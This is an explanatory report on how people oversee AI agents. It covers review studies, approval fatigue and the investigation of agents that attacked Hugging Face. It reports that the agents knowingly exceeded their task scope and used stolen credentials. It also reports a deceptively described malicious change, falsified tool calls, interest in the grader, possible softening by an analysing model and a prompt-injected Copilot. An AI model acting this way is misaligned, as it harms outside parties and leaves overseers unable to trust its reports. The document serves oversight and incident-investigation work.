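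In the groups that could not edit the flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each one. Editing barely helped. In the groups that could edit, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan in only 7% to 27% of cases on those three tasks. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear structure misled people, and one participant wrote that they "look nice". Because everyone saw a plan, the study can't show whether a convincing plan creates more misplaced trust than no plan, but it does show that letting people edit plans and approve steps did not reliably correct that trust.

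Current agents make fewer of these mistakes. That helps, but it may also give reviewers less reason to stay alert.

### Reviewing finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

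In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six affected participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote that it had added three items to a shopping cart. One participant read this self-report as if it were an action log and believed it, although the browser showed only two items.

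The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited text summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summary types, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

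For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence and compared it with the original display.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

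With so few participants, the difference in accuracy means little, and the true effect on confidence could be much smaller. One possible cause of that effect is the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers based these ticks on the agent's own record, so they also appeared beside requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. A display for the disk agent could mislead people in the same way by showing a green tick next to "nothing lost".

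Participants also wanted to see what the agent had not done, including sources it hadn't consulted and information it had looked for without success. Few action logs make this easy to find, because a reader has to notice that an entry is missing.

People can do better when they watch an agent and are ready to stop it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the two.

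### Approving one command after another

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. They could still be paying attention, because if 1 in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To measure attention, someone has to insert a dangerous request and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, a permission request displayed the command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

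In the same study, the auto mode classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Also asking a person to approve every command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These are Anthropic's own figures, published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database, and some may have rushed to finish a paid session. Engineers might well do better, but they would have to improve greatly on the testers' 13.6% catch rate before their approvals could be called a safeguard.

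Approval requests typically show a command rather than its effect on the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some reports fall in both groups. The reports can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes trouble, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

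The disk agent's request should therefore read "Permanently delete 212 files, including archived database logs?" rather than "Run clean-up tool?"

### What experienced users do

An Anthropic study from February 2026 examined how people use Claude Code. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% once users reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

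The figures suggest that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, but they don't measure how closely anyone watches. A user may interrupt because the agent has made a mistake or because the user wants something else. A user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied or may not be watching. To judge attention, a researcher would need to know how many errors users could have stopped and how many they did stop.

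The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users switching to the setting they had always preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have had good experiences with the agent.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that many of these rules in effect allowed it to run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that relies on approvals should therefore check whether its staff have turned them off.

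### Five hours of approvals

Suppose a company runs ten agents, and each asks for approval 60 times a day. One person spending 30 seconds on each request would need five hours a day to deal with all 600. But participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes to check a task with the new display, and at that pace 600 checks would take 37 hours. A single command is usually quicker to check than a whole task, but the engineer who has to decide about 212 files may need the four minutes.

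*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for situations where agents act faster than people can review their actions. It warns that this can begin long before a visible failure. If a company gives an overseer one hour a day to review 600 requests, each request gets six seconds.

Sending a reviewer fewer requests can even be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

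In a test set of 125 mostly difficult actions, the simulated reviewer and an automatic guard together let through 57% of dangerous actions when the guard referred everything to the reviewer, and 42% when it referred only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed how fatigue affects the reviewer instead of measuring it, so the simulation illustrates why referring fewer actions could help, but a company can't use it to work out how many requests its own staff can handle.

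The company could spend the overseer's hour differently. The table divides the 600 actions, with invented figures.

| Actions | Number a day | What the overseer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, or outside the agent's usual work | 12 | Approves or rejects each one before it runs | 48 minutes at four minutes each |
| Everything else | 588 | Checks a random sample of 24 afterwards | 12 minutes at 30 seconds each |

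The software would log all 600, and nobody would read the rest unless something went wrong.

A random sample is good for finding recurring faults. If 1% of the 588 actions share the same fault, the sample has about a 21% chance of including one on the first day and a 91% chance within ten days. If the overseer recognises the fault only half the time, the chance of finding it within ten days falls to 70%. Sampling offers little protection against a single disaster, because any one action has only a 4% chance of being in the sample, and the overseer sees it only after it has happened. Irreversible actions therefore belong in the first group even if they rarely go wrong.

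For those 12 live decisions, the screen should show what the action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and what the agent did not check. This roughly corresponds to Chen and colleagues' first and third levels. The agent's reasons should be available on request but don't need to be the most prominent, since many of the Magentic-UI participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Long reasoning texts and full lists of tool calls belong in the log, where an investigator can search them later.

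### Oversight in name only

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that having a human in the loop can shield an organisation from blame without giving anyone control. In the article's 2021 version, Green surveyed 40 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them.

The same could happen with the disk agent. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion at 02:14, as the 400th request of the shift. The log will show the engineer's name, the time and the approval, so the company can show that it followed the rule "deletion needs prior approval". If the archive turns out to be missing, the company can also blame the engineer. The EU's AI Act might not prevent this even for a high-risk agent, because it requires competent overseers but doesn't limit how many requests each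 one handles.

Green's objection is convincing when people have to approve hundreds of individual commands, and Anthropic's test supports it. It is weaker when people make a few decisions with the right information, as the operators of unmanned vehicles did.

Designers have responded by asking people less often and giving them more to decide each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which agents flag irreversible actions, state their uncertainty and let people redirect them mid-task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or return control so that the person can change its details. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which is some evidence that people engage more with larger decisions. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and participants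 in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted most of the flawed plans they saw.

How useful an alert is depends on what triggers it. Software can recognise many irreversible actions, such as deleting a file that has no backup, without relying on the agent's judgment. Alerts about unusual actions usually depend on a classifier, which will miss some and raise false alarms. Alerts about uncertainty depend on the agent's statements, so an overconfident agent won't raise one when it is wrong. The disk agent treated the archive as temporary files, so an alert for stated uncertainty would probably not have woken the engineer, but an alert for permanent deletion would have.

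Where possible, the wording of an alert should also come from the tool that will carry out the action. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the Singapore Consensus cites, anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A company can test whether its reviewers are in control of an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the agent's output and recording which ones reviewers catch. If reviewers miss too many, the company can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. An auditor could then compare the approvals in the log with each reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches only three of 20 planted errors, the company should first look at how many requests that person receives, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests increased.

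## What did the records show when agents did damage?

After a real incident, investigators have to work with whatever records exist. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is unusually well documented. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

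OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there, because the company invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They took no payment.

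The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal anything. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked, so the results are much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the company's.

### Matching messages to agents

The investigators had two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

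Wijk and colleagues needed both the messages and the transcripts. The agents signed messages with made-up names, so a message alone didn't show which run or model it came from. The matching transcript contained the action that sent the message and the reasoning that came before it. They could tell from the transcripts that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

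To check how many of the relevant agents their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the message activity. The messages came from a different system than the transcripts, so this check also compared two records, the method that worked best in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

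Once messages were matched to agents, the investigators could reconstruct the sequence of events. An agent posted the first message on the main message board on the evening of 8 July. On 10 July, another agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and shared them. The attack began early on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 60% of the messages and files concerned it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. Many of the runs stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

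### Agents that knew they were out of scope

The chains of thought showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

An action log could have shown that an agent attacked a server outside its task, but not whether the agent knew the server was off limits. Whether it knew affects what OpenAI should fix. These agents understood the limits of the task, so clearer instructions alone would probably have achieved little. Clearer instructions might have prevented the attack if the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

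OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automatic grader worked. Many of the agents were already convinced that their task was impossible. They may often have been right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way.

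Reasoning text can misstate a cause, as the experiments with hints showed, but it is worth taking seriously here because the agents' messages and actions fit the same account, and because the agents didn't seem to expect the grader to read their reasoning. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning made it more useful as evidence.

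### What the transcripts lacked

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day an agent joined the attack. They might not show which of two agents ran a command first if the commands were only seconds apart, which could matter when establishing which agent started something.

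Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which removed recent entries. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The missing activity may differ from the rest. For example, if environments reset more often when agents tried something risky, risky actions would be more common in the gaps. Some agents also communicated through other services, although this seems to have been a small minority of the traffic.

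Agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out that they had missed others.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts can show how the attackers behaved, but not what share of agents joined the attack, because the search left out many that didn't. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, including some already in the first set, of agents that had used the main message board.

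The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, they thought a term that often appeared in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. An investigator who depends on a company's selection of records should therefore ask how the company chose them and try to see a broader set before drawing conclusions about numbers or roles.

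### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the whole set contained 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it all. OpenAI allowed the investigators to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and at that rate they could run the same amount of text through a model in less than seven minutes.

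The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check because individual messages and pieces of reasoning made little sense out of context.

Some of the errors the investigators did catch were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

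A third error shows how an analyst's bias can soften a finding. An agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that their report may describe the agents too charitably, or make them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

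GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, especially since reading about agents that worked together against the rules might have encouraged it to do the same.

Because of this, they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have done a similar investigation in the time available.

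Some of their findings depend on the model more than others do. A text search can find the transcripts that mention the message board, and a person can check whether a transcript contains a particular message. The estimate that 60% of the messages concerned the attack depends on a model's classification of tens of thousands of messages. Statements about why the agents joined depend on excerpts that a model chose and often summarised, so they deserve more caution.

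Future investigators could reduce the problem by having a second, unrelated model analyse a sample of the transcripts. They could also insert invented misconduct into copies of the transcripts and count how often the analysing model reports it. A developer may object to giving raw chains of thought to a competitor's model, but it could run an openly published model on its own computers.

### What Hugging Face could see

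Hugging Face's own forensic analysis of the same attack found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That duration fits the reconstruction from OpenAI's records, in which the attack began early on 11 July and ended on 13 July. The true number of actions may be higher, because investigators reportedly retrieved only some of Hugging Face's logs.

A victim's logs can show which requests reached its servers and what they did there, but usually not why an agent sent them or which other agents helped prepare them. If the agent used stolen credentials, the logs may not even show that it was an agent. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

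OpenAI had most of the missing information in its transcripts but did not find it until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. Stored transcripts alone don't warn anyone during an attack, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes monitoring that was not running.

Comparing Hugging Face's logs with the transcripts would be a good test of the estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity. The comparison would have to include actions against other targets, because OpenAI later reported that credentials on four more platforms had been compromised. Wijk and colleagues did not make this comparison. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

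### Late news about the Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. The Australian government had to rely more on OpenAI in the case of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

OpenAI learned of the access at least a month after it happened, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened. The government found out another 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the access. If OpenAI needed that time to work out what had happened, better logs could have shortened the second delay too. Otherwise, the remedy is a rule about when to tell the people affected.

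Late notice can also lead to the loss of evidence. An organisation has no reason to keep its logs beyond the usual period until it learns of an incident. If a portal's operator deletes access logs after 60 days, every entry from June will be gone by 10 September. If it deletes them after 90 days, the entries from before 12 June will be gone. The developer's transcripts could then be the only detailed record, and the victim would have no way to check them.

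An incident record should therefore include the agent's actions and the times when the developer's staff first saw signs of the access, concluded that their own agent was responsible, and told the victim. A 15-day reporting deadline, counted from when the company became aware, would have expired before 10 September if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. An outsider who knows only that the access happened "in August" can't tell whether OpenAI learned of it before that date.

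### Who caused the AWS outage?

People may agree that damage occurred but disagree about whether an agent caused it. Reports linked an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to Kiro, the company's coding agent, but Amazon disputed the link.

Such a dispute can persist even when both sides have the facts right. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent deletes and rebuilds a system that customers are using. It could do this only because the engineer's account had wider permissions than anyone intended. The company can say that a person set the permissions badly, and a critic can say that the agent chose a destructive repair. Both would be right, but they could still disagree about which cause matters more.

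To establish what happened, the record has to show the request, any approval, whether the agent or the engineer issued the delete command, which of them first suggested it, and who had granted the permissions.

Some questions about blame also require experiments. Investigators could run the agent repeatedly on a copy of the system to see whether the deletion was typical, then repeat the test with narrower permissions. If the agent asks for wider permissions or looks for a way around the limits, correcting the permissions on the engineer's account would not be enough.

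### Sorting the causes

In their paper on incident analysis, Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They note that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal reporting systems that collect detailed data on accidents and near-misses. Investigators use the data to study single cases and to find patterns across many. A near-miss with an agent, such as a deletion that someone stopped just in time, can reveal the same fault as an accident, with much less harm.

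Their framework divides possible causes into three types. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, contextual factors come from its surroundings, and cognitive factors are errors such as misunderstanding a request. The table applies these types to the Hugging Face attack.

| Type of cause | Possible example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some cases | Training records and access to the model |
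| Contextual | The agents received impossible tasks, then requests from other agents | Instructions, messages and tool results |
| Cognitive | The agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained an answer | Chain of thought and the grader's actual settings |

The records supported the contextual and cognitive explanations fairly well. The system factor is more speculative. A researcher mentioned the training as a possible explanation, but the investigators had no mandate to look into it. This gap matters because OpenAI can remove impossible tasks from a test without changing a model's tendency to join other agents in misconduct.

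An incident often has more than one type of cause. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which security researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive information by putting malicious instructions in an email. The email was a contextual factor, but the system was also at fault for following the instructions.

### What access do investigators need?

Two weeks after the attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 cases at major AI developers in a May 2026 report.

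METR thinks an investigation should first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. The investigation should then find what in training led to the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The next table compares the access METR asked for with the access its staff and their colleague from Redwood received at OpenAI.

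| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
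| An assessment of the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |

The first gap is probably the most serious. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible, or if they had never found the messages. A developer could instead keep such a model in a secure environment and let investigators run it there.

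METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI were a narrower investigation of this kind.

### Who decides what the public may read?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators could say at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and they said it had not. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others, so readers have to trust the investigators' wording for those.

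The investigators also disclose that, while drafting the report, they knew a harsh one might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the same pressure will exist wherever a developer can refuse access next time.

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks all developers of the most advanced models to accept embedded evaluators. The signatories want these evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models, to have full editorial control, and to accept no payment that depends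 on their findings.

Evaluators already in place at a company could ask it to preserve a model or logs on the day of an incident, whereas the investigators arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Under its proposal, evaluators would start with the monitoring of agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models.

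Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "we monitor every agent during testing" suits this approach well because a single unmonitored test would disprove it. Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores their findings.

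Anthropic has given the most detailed description of how this would work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six people, who may also publish their analyses of incidents. Anthropic can't veto a publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

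These terms are better for readers than those of the Hugging Face investigation, because they limit in advance what the company may remove. But the evaluators normally can't see customer data or details of the models' architecture. This information could matter if an agent damaged a customer's systems or if a change of architecture made its reasoning harder to read. Six people would also face the same problem of scale as the three at OpenAI if another incident produced a thousand long transcripts.

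Investigators also need to know whether the software that produces the records is reliable. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Testing before an incident is useful because the developer can still fix the system before investigators have to depend on it.

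OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
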